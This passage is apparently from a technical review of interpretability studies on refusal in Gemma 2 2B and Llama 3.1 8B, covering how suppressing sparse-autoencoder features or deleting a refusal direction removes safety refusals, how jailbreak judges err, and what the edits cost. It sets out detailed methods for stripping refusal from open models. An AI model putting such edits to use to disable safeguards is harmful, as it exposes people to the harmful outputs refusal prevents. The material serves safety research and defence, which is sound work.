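For the main test, the researchers took 100 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They multiplied the activations of the chosen features by a negative number at every token, including those the model generated, and used HarmBench's classifier to check whether each answer did what the request asked. The combined method produced effective feature sets for both models.

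A separate test on Gemma compared five edit strengths. The share of answers counted as successful jailbreaks was 29% at the weakest strength and 68% at the one used in the main experiment. It peaked at 75% at the next strength up and fell to 70% at the strongest. Beyond the peak, stronger edits seem to spoil more answers than they free from refusal.

When the group held the features at positive values on 100 harmless instructions, both models began to refuse, but Llama's answers degenerated outside a narrow range of values.

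### Judging whether a model complied

These success rates depend heavily on the judge. Editing activations can make a model incoherent, and an incoherent answer is neither a refusal nor a useful response. Suppose one edit, tested on 100 harmful requests, produces 40 real answers, 30 refusals and 30 strings of gibberish, while a gentler edit produces 50 real answers and 50 refusals. A judge that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as success gives the first edit 70% and the second 50%, even though the second produces more real answers.

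Arditi and colleagues used a phrase list of this kind in their main experiments. They knew that it could not detect incoherent answers, so they added Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. Yeo and colleagues found that its successor, Llama Guard 3, had a similar weakness. They pushed Llama harder than in the main experiment and collected some of the bad answers. One repeated a single word, another gave advice on a lawful subject instead of the one in the request, and a third listed near-identical entries. Phrase matching and Llama Guard counted these as successful jailbreaks, but HarmBench's classifier did not. (The paper's main text describes the opposite problem, that Llama Guard often gives incoherent answers low risk scores. The examples fit the appendix, which reports that it often flags nonsense as unsafe.)

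Other comparisons with human labels give a mixed picture of these judges:

- In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a phrase-based rule counted 23% of failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard agreed with the human majority about 80% of the time and had the lowest false positive rate of the six judges tested.
- *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe.
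- *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested the same version of Llama Guard as Yeo's group and found 94.8% agreement with human raters on 97 answers. Of 67 answers that the classifier had flagged, both raters called only four incoherent.

The last result suggests that gibberish inflates success rates only slightly when an edit leaves the model mostly intact. Yeo and colleagues chose their examples from a model they had deliberately edited too strongly, so the examples show that gibberish can be counted as a success, but not how often this happens.

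A classifier of harmful content can also misjudge coherent text, because a text can contain harmful content without the model having done what was asked. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that WildGuard's classifier inflated apparent success by 41 to 68% on attacks that hide a request in code or an encoding, since it could flag an exchange that only repeated the request.

HarmBench's classifier is a better choice, but it also makes mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 answers. HarmBench's classifier matched the labels on 88.3% of them, and the best judge, which breaks each request into smaller questions, matched on 92.3%. Since the classifier gets about 12 in every 100 verdicts wrong, a difference of a few points between two edits is little evidence that one works better than the other.

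One way to deal with gibberish is to exclude incoherent answers from the rates, as in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). This works poorly for comparing edits that do different amounts of damage. In the example above, the first edit would score 40 out of 70, or 57%, and still beat the gentler edit. Counting gibberish as failure ranks them correctly, with 40% for the first edit and 50% for the gentler one.

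Jailbreak evaluations had this problem before feature edits did. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because the jailbreaks that got past safety training also tended to make models less capable. An edit's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how the edit affected the model's general ability.

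### What each edit cost

Yeo and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on the models' own answers to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and on passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary writing. They also measured accuracy on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the table, "features" means the combined method, and changes from the unedited model are in points.

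| | Gemma 2 2B, unedited | Gemma, direction deleted | Gemma, features | Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | Llama, direction deleted | Llama, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on Alpaca | 0.291 | 0.337 | 0.310 | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.224 |
| Loss on the Pile | 2.852 | 2.944 | 2.891 | 1.840 | 1.869 | 1.960 |
| GSM8K | 62.2% | 59.8% (−2.4) | 60.1% (−2.1) | 83.7% | 84.4% (+0.7) | 84.2% (+0.5) |
| ARC | 73.7% | 69.4% (−4.3) | 72.9% (−0.8) | 81.7% | 81.1% (−0.6) | 77.6% (−4.1) |

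Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. On Llama, the feature edit raised the loss on Alpaca by 0.079, which means the geometric mean of p fell by about 8%. Deleting the direction lowered that mean by about 0.5%. On Gemma, deleting the direction had the larger effect, lowering the mean by about 4.5%, compared with about 2% for the feature edit.

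The math scores are too close to show a difference between the two edits. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems, so the gaps of 0.3 and 0.2 points amount to about four and three problems. On ARC, the gap is 3.5 points in both models, but a different edit scores higher in each.

Yeo and colleagues suggest that Llama is more sensitive to interventions, possibly because it is larger. This explanation is incomplete, because deleting the refusal direction damaged Llama less than Gemma. Llama seems to be sensitive specifically to feature edits. All four ways of choosing features raised its loss on Alpaca to between 0.215 and 0.251, even though they differed in how much refusal they removed. The cause may be something the four edits share, such as the SAEs or the way the researchers applied them. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this in Phi-3 Mini by attaching the SAE without changing any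 feature, but Yeo's tables include no such control.

Dropping the reconstruction error would be one such shared cause, but the Gemma results make it unlikely. Replacing a single layer's activations with the SAE's bare reconstruction raised Gemma's loss on Alpaca answers from 0.299 to at least 0.424. The feature edit raised it only to 0.310, so the researchers must have added the error back. If they did the same for Llama, the damage must come from the scaled features. Negative scaling has no effect where a feature is off, so some of the chosen features must be active on Llama's ordinary text. The researchers report that refusal features are barely active on harmless prompts, but even that low activity was apparently enough to damage Llama's performance.

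On Gemma, the features may seem to do little damage partly because removing the refusal direction did an unusual amount. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from the largest model in each of five families, ARC scores changed by between −0.4 and +0.7 points. Yeo's group saw a 4.3-point drop on Gemma. A model with 2 billion parameters may be easier to damage, but the choice of direction could also be a cause. Selecting it partly for its small effect on harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, might have reduced the difference between the two methods on Gemma.

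The original study found the most consistent loss on TruthfulQA, where deleting the direction lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of those models. Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. Neither GSM8K nor ARC covers this area, and Yeo and colleagues did not run TruthfulQA, so it is unknown whether editing features would avoid the loss.

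### An uneven comparison

Attribution patching alone preserved accuracy better than the combined method in three of the four comparisons, and Llama's GSM8K score rose by 1.8 points. The paper's text credits the combined method with the smallest drop everywhere except Llama on ARC, but its table contradicts this. Attribution patching alone also removed much less refusal, and an edit can preserve accuracy simply because it changes little. The comparison between features and the refusal direction calls for the same caution, because the researchers did not adjust the two edits to remove equal amounts of refusal before comparing their effects on accuracy. At the strongest setting tried on Gemma, the feature edit lowered ARC accuracy to 69%, about the same level as deleting the direction did.

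The choice of prompts favored the features. Yeo and colleagues derived both the features and the direction from the harmful prompts they tested on, whereas Arditi and colleagues tested on separate prompts. In their main test, Yeo and colleagues also chose a new set of features for every prompt but kept the direction fixed. They justify this by saying they wanted to find the causes of refusal, not to build an edit that works on new requests. Such an edit would need one set of features chosen in advance, which might remove less refusal.

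The tests for side effects used harmless text, which contains no harmful request to select features from, so the researchers could not choose features for each prompt. They instead averaged the side effects over feature sets derived from the three harmful benchmarks. The success rates and the side effects therefore seem to have been measured on somewhat different edits. The researchers' experiment on separate categories of harm, which used one fixed feature set per category, is closer to a practical test.

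Negative scaling is also the stronger edit, because it pushes past zero, while directional ablation stops there. A strong enough negative push might suppress a refusal that other parts of the model produce. The result therefore shows that these features can control refusal, but not that the model depends on them. The weakest setting on Gemma already pushed past zero and had a success rate of only 29%, so switching the same features off would probably have removed even less refusal.

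The researchers edited features only at the layers that contained the chosen ones, but they deleted the direction at every layer. Editing fewer layers can make the features less effective, because later layers can restore a refusal signal that was removed earlier, but it can also do less damage. That may explain part of the features' advantage on Gemma, and it makes the greater damage they did on Llama more surprising. Deleting the direction at only the layers where features were edited would have shown how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of layers.

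## Removing refusal for one category of harm at a time

Removing refusal for only one category of harm requires features specific to that category. Yeo and colleagues found such features in the same two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but suppressing them removed much less refusal than suppressing a few features shared by all the categories.

### Common and specific features

The prompts came from CatQA, a collection of harmful questions in 11 categories. The researchers kept the seven categories in which the unedited models refused more than 80% of the questions: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, and adult content. For each category, they used the combined method from their main test to choose a fixed set of features.

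Seven features appeared in all seven sets in Gemma, and ten did in Llama. Yeo and colleagues call these features common and the rest of each category's set specific. If each set had 20 features, as in the main test, each category has 13 specific features in Gemma and 10 in Llama. A "specific" feature can still appear in as many as six of the seven sets, and the group noticed that some, such as those for violence, legal terms or consequences, appeared in several.

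The researchers then suppressed the common features alone, a category's own specific features alone, or specific features from other categories, and measured how often the model answered the category's harmful questions. Suppressing the common features worked best in every category. The researchers were surprised that it beat even suppressing the category's own specific features. In Llama, suppressing the specific features did almost nothing. In Gemma, it removed somewhat more refusal, but still less than suppressing the common features, even though there were fewer common features. The paper charts these results as normalized scores without printed values, so the ranking of the edits is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

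The experiment may have underestimated the effect of the specific features. While suppressing one group of features, the researchers froze the other at its original values to measure each group's effect separately. For the specific features, this captures only direct effects on refusal, not those that pass through the common features. If a fraud feature contributes to refusal only by activating a common feature, freezing the common feature cancels the effect of suppressing the fraud feature. The same edit might still remove refusal in an actual attempt, where nothing else is frozen.

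Suppressing a category's full set of features, both common and specific, worked better for some categories than others. In both models it was least effective for child abuse and adult content, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to how extreme these requests are. The models may also refuse these requests through features that the search missed. Dense edits can also affect some subjects more than others, even when they aren't aimed at any subject, as in the very large model that Shi and colleagues edited.

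Other studies suggest that models represent different kinds of harm only partly separately. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers eleven kinds of refusal, describes a shared core of features alongside category-specific ones. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) studies weights rather than SAE features, and installing refusal rather than removing it. For each of several domains, the researchers selected the 1% of weight rows with the highest scores. In Qwen3 8B, the selections for hate and crime shared 44.5% of their combined rows, and those for medical and legal requests shared 28.7%. The overlap between either of the first two domains and either of the last two was at most 13%. It might therefore be easier to separate crime from medical advice than from hate. But overlap is weak evidence of which rows an edit has to change, because two scoring methods chose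 sets that overlapped by only 3 to 6%, and both sets installed refusal well.

### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues explain the CatQA result as a chain of features. Features for harmful concepts respond to particular words in the request. For example, one labeled "risky behavior" was active on the word "overdosing". The harmful-concept features activate others that concern caution or approval, and this second group makes the model begin its answer with "I". The second group is most active on the closing chat tokens, the fixed markers between the user's message and the model's answer. Yeo and colleagues therefore rename the specific features "harm features" and the common ones "refusal features".

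To test the link between the two, the researchers suppressed the harm features and measured how much the activity of the refusal features fell on the closing tokens:

suppression rate = (activity before − activity after) / activity before

They also recorded the fall in the probability that the answer starts with "I". As a control, they suppressed 100 times as many features, chosen at random. The results are averages over the seven categories.

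| | Gemma, harm features | Gemma, random features | Llama, harm features | Llama, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression rate of refusal features | 48% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Fall in the probability of "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Harm features clearly influence refusal features, strongly enough to affect the first word of the answer. This supports the suspicion that freezing the common features hid part of the specific features' effect. But these measurements cover only the first word. Yeo and colleagues do not report how many harmful questions the models went on to answer when the refusal features were free to respond, a figure that an attempt at selective removal would need.

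The control is also weaker than its size suggests, since most of the random features were probably inactive and scaling them did nothing. A stricter control would have used features that were just as active on the prompt but unrelated to harm. The harm features had a further advantage because the search had picked them for their estimated effect on the probability of "I".

Disguised requests provide further evidence about the chain. WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset, contains harmful requests, some stated plainly and others reworded to look harmless. Gemma and Llama each answered about 70% of the reworded ones. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite these in openly harmful terms, and kept the pairs in which the model answered the disguised version but refused the open one. Refusal features were less active on the disguised versions than on the open ones, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama.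 When the model refused the disguised version too, the difference was only 18% in Gemma and 10% in Llama.

When a disguise succeeded, the harm features were 49% less active than on the open request in Gemma. In Llama they were only 10% less active, even though the refusal features were much less active. Harm features therefore seem to be one of several inputs to refusal, at least in Llama, and suppressing them might leave the other inputs strong enough to cause a refusal.

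In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers reported a similar chain in one of the company's Claude models. The model put the word "bomb" together from its letters, which activated features for bombs and weapons. These activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which made "I" more likely as the first word of its response. This trace covers a single prompt, but it comes from a different model and method.

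### Tracing refusal back to concepts

Before the CatQA experiment, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B to find features that contribute to refusal. Arditi had also led the original work on the refusal direction.

The researchers started from the dot product r·h at layer 15 on the last token of the prompt, which measures how strongly the model is heading toward refusal. They then computed its gradient g with respect to the activations at layer 5. The gradient is the direction in which a small change at layer 5 would raise r·h fastest. To find out which features lie along it, they used each feature's decoder vector dᵢ to calculate a score:

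score of feature i = sum over the prompt's tokens of g·dᵢ

A high score means that adding a little of the feature early on should push the model toward refusal.

They tried this on three harmless prompts that Gemma normally answers. The prompts asked for a strategy for hugging a person, instructions for running a lab experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. For the hugging prompt, the highest-scoring feature concerned sexual content, while features for greetings and social gestures scored among the lowest. High-scoring features for the lab prompt concerned death and infectious disease, and those for the payment prompt concerned danger and scams.

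When the researchers added one of the high-scoring features to the prompt's tokens, the model often refused and gave a reason related to that feature. With the scam feature, it declined to explain how to scam people, even though the prompt hadn't asked for that. With the infectious disease feature, it warned of a potentially dangerous pathogen. The researchers did not edit the answer's tokens, so the feature must have worked by changing how the model processed the prompt.

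In the comments on the post, Arditi called the three prompts "very cherry-picked". He thinks the method works for prompts close to the border of refusal, and that even there it depends on the phrasing. A reader objected that models often make up their reasons for refusing after the fact, so the stated reason is poor evidence of the cause. Arditi agreed that this happens, but found it interesting that the stated reasons here corresponded to the added features.

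A larger gap is that Lee, Breck and Arditi added features to cause refusals but did not remove any to prevent them. A selective edit would have to work on prompts that the model already refuses. Lee and colleagues suspect that their method would work less well on these prompts, because r·h may be saturated there and the gradient would carry little information.

The experiment also suggests that editing harm features could change what the model takes a question to be about. If adding a scam feature makes a question about payment look like one about scams, suppressing it could make a question about scams look like one about payment. The model might then stop refusing but answer a different question. One of the bad answers from Yeo's over-edited Llama was of this kind. Refusal features avoid this problem because they carry little information about the subject, but for the same reason they can't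 be used to target one subject.

### Reading features instead of editing them

Features may be more useful for predicting what a model will do than for changing it. Yeo and colleagues trained two kinds of linear classifier on plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak. One used the full residual stream at the best layer, and the other used only the activations of the refusal features. They then tested both on new plain harmful requests and on disguised ones that the model had answered.

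| Accuracy | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, residual stream | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama, residual stream | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Llama, refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The researchers counted "harmless" as the correct label for the disguised requests, because the model had treated them as harmless. The refusal features' far higher scores therefore reflect how well they predict whether the model will refuse, not how well they recognize disguised harm. The dense classifier's score of 0.03 on Llama means that it labeled 97% of the disguised harmful requests as harmful, as a safety filter should. It still may not have been a good filter, because the results include no harmless requests, and a classifier that labeled everything harmful would have scored about the same.

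The comparison does show that refusal features track the model's refusals more closely than a classifier trained on the whole residual stream does. This could be useful for monitoring, because a jailbreak may be succeeding when a dense classifier flags a request as harmful but the refusal features stay inactive. However, the dense classifier could overfit more easily because it had thousands of inputs, compared with only seven or ten for the sparse one. A fairer baseline would have been the single number r·h, which also measures refusal and needs no SAE, but Yeo and colleagues did not test it.

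Identifying the category of harm doesn't require an SAE either. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the residual stream to sort harmful prompts into ten overlapping categories. Its AUROC, the probability that a prompt from the category scores higher than one from outside it, ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. The average was already 0.903 at the first layer. The model's activations therefore contain plenty of information about the category of harm, though much of it probably comes directly from the words of the prompt. This does not mean that the model uses a separate mechanism to refuse each category.

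### What a selectivity test would report

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three requirements for an edit. It should preserve fluency and unrelated abilities, preserve behavior closely related to the target, and keep preserving that related behavior under new conditions such as jailbreak attempts. They reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks for editing activations. Only two included a test of related behavior, and none included a test of whether it held up under new conditions.

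In their own experiments, they used dense vectors to reduce over-refusal and tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, none of five edits lowered the safety score on plain harmful requests by more than 10 percentage points. When a jailbreak prompt preceded the same requests, the score fell by 19 to 30 points. An edit that seems selective on plain prompts can therefore still weaken refusal of harmful requests when a jailbreak is added.

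Work on over-refusal asks whether an edit can separate harmless requests from harmful ones. *Single Feature Tips the Balance* reports that it can, with a change to one SAE feature that reduced over-refusal while maintaining safety. Separating one kind of harm from another is a different task, and it needs its own measurements. Let

s(j, k) = attack success rate on category k after the edit for category j − attack success rate on category k before it

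With seven categories, this gives a table of 49 numbers. The seven with j = k are the intended effects, and the other 42 are spillover. An edit for fraud is selective if it raises success by 60 points on fraud and 3 points on each other category. If it raised success on the other categories by 55 points, it would be removing refusal in general. A full report would use prompts that were not used to choose the features, include disguised requests and tests of general ability, and give the same table for directional ablation with a direction computed from each category. The two methods should be compared at settings that remove about the same amount of refusal in the target category.

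The closest published example covers two kinds of refusal, only one of which concerns harm. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. Khindkar and Povarova used Gemma 2 9B and an SAE trained on the chat model. For each kind of refusal, they zero-ablated a few hundred features at one middle layer that were more active on those prompts than on ordinary questions.

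| Gemma 2 9B | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses questions about itself | Refuses ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Features for harmful requests removed | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Features for questions about itself removed | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Each edit reduced the kind of refusal it targeted and barely affected the other, while removing random features changed nothing. This is good evidence that zero ablation can be selective, but the sample was small, with 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind. The fall from 100% to 35% overstates the change, because a language model that judged the answers found that most of those that were no longer refusals were evasive instead. The average rise in compliance was too small to distinguish from zero.

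Selectivity also depended on the layer. Near the end of the network, removing the features for harmful requests raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and compliance with questions about the model by 0.65 points. The features there mostly concerned apologies and warnings, which appear in both kinds of refusal. This fits the chain described by Yeo and colleagues, in which different concepts lead to the same refusal features. But harmful requests and questions about a system prompt share little vocabulary, so they should be easier to separate than fraud and economic harm.

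Much less data is available for separate categories of harm. Yeo and colleagues plotted the effect of each category's full set of features on that category, and the effect of category-specific features on their own and other categories with the common features frozen. They did not publish the effect of one category's full set on the other six, or how much any of these edits reduced general ability. They also did not test deleting the refusal direction on the same CatQA questions, so its selectivity can't be compared with that of the feature edits.

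## Refusal features that switch on when others are removed

Switching off features removes one kind of refusal only if no other features become active in their place. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) found that others often do. The paper covers Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the models in which Yeo's group had earlier suppressed about twenty features by negative scaling. Prakash and colleagues instead used zero ablation and added the reconstruction error back, which tests more directly whether the model needs the features.

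### A separate search for every request

The researchers looked for the smallest set of features whose removal would make the model answer a harmful request. They repeated the search for each of 861 requests from a collection compiled by Arditi and colleagues.

As in Yeo's study, the candidates were the features at each layer whose decoder vectors were most similar to the refusal direction, but this search left out the earliest layers. The researchers added candidates until switching them all off made the model answer, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

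They then pruned the pool, using the probability that the answer starts with "I" as a quick measure of refusal. With the pool switched off, they let a few randomly chosen features at a time back on and calculated

change = |P("I") before − P("I") after| / P("I") before

They kept those features as important if the change exceeded a set threshold and dropped them otherwise. They did this in three random orders and kept only the features that survived all three.

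| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the unedited model answered | 4 of 861 | 71 of 861 |
| Answered with the pruned features off | 33% | 70% |
| Distinct features over all requests | 2,538 | 110 |
| Refusals flipped by removing equally many random active features | 5 | 0 |

The random features here were all active on the request, which makes them a stricter control than those in the experiment on separate categories of harm.

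The researchers allowed up to 20 times as many candidate features per layer in Gemma as in Llama, because Llama's answers soon degenerated as the pool grew. The difference between Gemma's 2,538 features and Llama's 110 therefore doesn't show that refusal is more spread out in Gemma. The researchers also give no success rate for deleting the refusal direction on the same requests, so the experiment can't show which edit removes more refusal.

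### Silent features that turned out to matter

Prakash and colleagues found that 1,656 of the features they had identified in Gemma and 77 of those in Llama were inactive on the requests. Leaving these features out of the zero ablation reduced the number of requests answered from about 284 to 103 in Gemma and from about 603 to 372 in Llama, even though setting an inactive feature to zero should have no effect. They conclude that these features become active when others are turned off, and keep the model refusing.

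Suppose, for example, that the model refuses whenever the activations of two features, A and B, add up to at least 3. A is in an early layer and has an activation of 4 on a certain request. B is in a later layer, and its encoder computes 3 − A/2. B counts as off when this value is below the SAE's threshold of 2.

| Edit | A | B | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
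| A off | 0 | 3 | 3 | Refuses |
| B off | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| A multiplied by −1 | −4 | 5 | 1 | Answers |

Removing feature A or feature B alone changes nothing, so testing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. A search limited to active features would find A but not B. Prakash and colleagues tried such a search, adapted from O'Brien's. Ablating the features it found gave success rates of at most 10% in Gemma and 7% in Llama.

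The last row of the table may explain why about twenty features were enough for Yeo's group. Negative scaling makes A oppose refusal, which can outweigh B even though B becomes stronger. Zero ablation only removes A, so the edit must also include B.

Compensation also makes selective edits harder to design. If A is a feature for fraud and B switches on when A is removed, an edit meant to remove refusals about fraud must switch off both. Studying how the unedited model refuses questions about fraud would not reveal B. If B also supports refusals about weapons, the edit will weaken those refusals too.

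Directional ablation is less vulnerable to this compensation because it doesn't depend on which features are active. If A and B both write along the refusal direction, deleting that direction removes B's contribution as soon as B switches on. Only features that cause refusal through some other direction can compensate.

The pruning method can miss backups. With A and B both off, letting A back on restores the refusal, so the method keeps A. Letting B back on then changes nothing, because B stays inactive while A is active, so the method drops B. The resulting set contains only A, and the model still refuses when A alone is removed. In the opposite order, the method would keep only B. Since the researchers kept only features that the method kept in all three random orders, they could have lost both. This may be one reason two thirds of Gemma's refusals survived, and it means the search could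 underestimate the amount of compensation.

### Modelling pairs of features

Testing every pair of features for compensation is impractical, since 2,538 features form more than 3.2 million pairs. Prakash and colleagues instead used a factorization machine, a model common in recommender systems that can learn about pairs from sparse data. It predicts a score from the feature activations xᵢ:

score = w₀ + sum over features of wᵢxᵢ + sum over pairs of (vᵢ·vⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

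The weight wᵢ is the effect of feature i by itself. The vector vᵢ is a list of numbers, 20 in this case, that describes how the feature combines with others. If vᵢ and vⱼ point in similar directions, the two features together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The machine needs only these 20 numbers per feature to cover all the pairs, or about 51,000 for 2,538 features.

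The researchers trained the machine to distinguish 521 harmful requests from 521 everyday instructions, which it did with 98% accuracy on new examples. They then left out the silent features and instead switched off, along with the active ones, features whose vectors resembled those of the features they had already found. This raised the success rate from 12% to 31% in Gemma and from 43% to 57% in Llama. Both rates were still lower than with the silent features included, although the number of distinct features had grown to 2,702 in Gemma and 556 in Llama.

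As a comparison, the researchers ranked Llama's features by their weights in a linear classifier, which ignores interactions between pairs of features. Ablating the top features flipped only 101 refusals. They take this as evidence that refusal features interact nonlinearly. But only the factorization machine's ranking started from features already known to affect refusal, which could explain some of the gap.

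The machine is also poorly suited to finding backup features. It learns from unedited runs, in which a feature like B is off. A feature whose activation is always zero adds nothing to either sum, so the machine can't learn how it combines with others. It finds features that tend to be active together on harmful requests rather than features that replace each other.

In Llama, many of the added features seem to feed into the earlier ones, much as harm features feed into refusal features. Switching off only the added features flipped 330 of 372 refusals. It also turned off 12% of the earlier features that had been active and reduced the activity of the rest by 81% on average. In Gemma, switching off only the added features flipped just eight refusals and barely affected the earlier features.

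### Backups or counterweights

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had already found compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they disabled one attention layer as the model completed factual statements, a later attention layer often gained influence on the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce support for the leading answer, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost support. They left open whether the same happens with features, and the silent refusal features suggest that it does.

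Compensation can also happen without a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. If removing a head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and possibly 30% of it came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model converts it into probabilities. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

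Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating units were already active before the edit. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They reduced this signal in steps rather than deleting it, and measured 81 units later in the network. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup would do nothing until the signal was mostly gone and then switch on. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights, which push against the signal in the intact model and push less as it weakens.

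Such opposition seems to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Gemma and Llama 3, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer's contribution is stronger. Removing a feature from one layer would therefore also reduce the next layer's reversal of it, so the net loss would be smaller than expected.

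The silent refusal features could also be counterweights, because a threshold can make a gradual response look like a switch. In the example, the value that B's encoder computes rises steadily from 1 to 3 as A falls from 4 to 0, but the SAE shows nothing until that value reaches 2. The SAEs used for Gemma have such thresholds (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). Reducing the active features in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their neurons, would help to tell the two explanations apart. This would be useful because the strength of the counterweights was partly predictable from the model's weights. If that holds for refusal, researchers could estimate which features will compensate before they make an edit.

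### Where the silent features switched on

In Llama, some of the apparent compensation may be a side effect of the edit. After the researchers switched off the active features, 74% of the silent ones became active on fixed tokens in the chat format. About 97% of these did so on the marker that opens every text. A token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so features that switch on at the opening marker are responding to the edit, regardless of whether the user's request is harmful.

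The SAE's readings on this marker are also unreliable. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that the SAEs used for Llama were trained without it, and Lieberum and colleagues also excluded it for Gemma. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe how models direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, so a distortion there could affect everything that follows. This objection applies less to Gemma's results, because its silent features switched on at many different tokens and the opening marker accounted for only 16% of the activity.

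The researchers also clamped these features to positive values on the opening marker and gave the models harmless requests. Gemma called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher values it refused to discuss it. Llama didn't refuse, but its answers broke down into repetition, sometimes of the word "no". Gemma's features can evidently cause refusal, but this doesn't show that they normally act as backups. The search selected them for their similarity to the refusal direction, so turning them up should cause refusal either way.

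Other experiments suggest that compensation is far from universal. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* reports that zeroing a single feature flipped up to 82.5% of refusals. The most specialized features had the largest effects, apparently because no other feature had the same function, while broad features overlapped with several others. This is encouraging for selective edits, which need specialized features. Attempts to restore refusal after a jailbreak rarely worked, which suggests, according to the paper, that refusal depends on several features together.

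Khindkar and Povarova's results may also reflect compensation. Removing 250 features for harmful requests from a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B raised compliance by 0.85 points on their five-point scale. Removing 250 from an earlier layer raised it by only 0.05. Later layers may have restored refusal after the early edit, or the early features may have contributed little to it in the first place.

Developers can use compensation to protect a model. Young suggests that newer models might keep more refusal after an edit if their later layers compensate more strongly, and cites work that deliberately trains for this. One method randomly deletes the refusal direction during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals. This cuts attack success by about 95%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) is more systematic. It finds a refusal direction, blocks it during further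 training so that the model has to develop another, and then blocks both to produce a third. An edit that removes one of these directions would leave the others in place.

### What the features represent

Prakash and colleagues looked up descriptions of their features that GPT-4o mini had written from the texts on which each feature is most active. They report that most of the features in both models concern programming and punctuation, but the numbers in their appendix are lower. Of Llama's 110 features, 22 concern punctuation and 4 programming, together just under a quarter. Seven concern harm, violence or safety, seven sexual themes, and three morality. More than half fit no group. In Gemma, a keyword search of the descriptions found 477 features for programming or punctuation, 182 for law, and 76 for harm, violence or safety.

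The researchers suggest that the descriptions may be poor, or that the features may represent general grammatical structure. Both seem possible. A description based on a feature's strongest activations can miss what the feature does at lower values, and refusal features are most active on the tokens between the request and the answer, which are a kind of formatting. But if the descriptions are right, switching these features off would interfere with ordinary writing and code.

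The researchers ran Llama on 2,586 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline, to find out which kinds of harm each feature responds to. The prompts fall into five categories: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, privacy violations and copyright violations. The researchers assigned a feature to every category in which it was active on at least one prompt. Most of the features were active on dangerous or sensitive topics, often along with other categories.

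Three people then labeled 70 features, 40 from the search and 30 chosen at random, using the descriptions and the texts on which each feature was most active. The majority label matched the activation-based label only 13.4% of the time, with partial credit for partial matches.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the labeling rule, which assigns a category on the basis of a single weak activation. Of the 23 random features that were active on any of the prompts, 15 were active in all five categories, so the rule can't identify the features for one kind of harm. A stricter rule, such as requiring a feature to be much more active in one category than in the others, might produce labels closer to people's judgments. The researchers expect that a larger SAE with more specific features would also help.

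### What removing them cost

The paper says cross-entropy loss rises slightly more for features than for the refusal direction. The figures in its appendix, measured on 100 texts from each dataset, show that "slightly" understates the damage to Llama.

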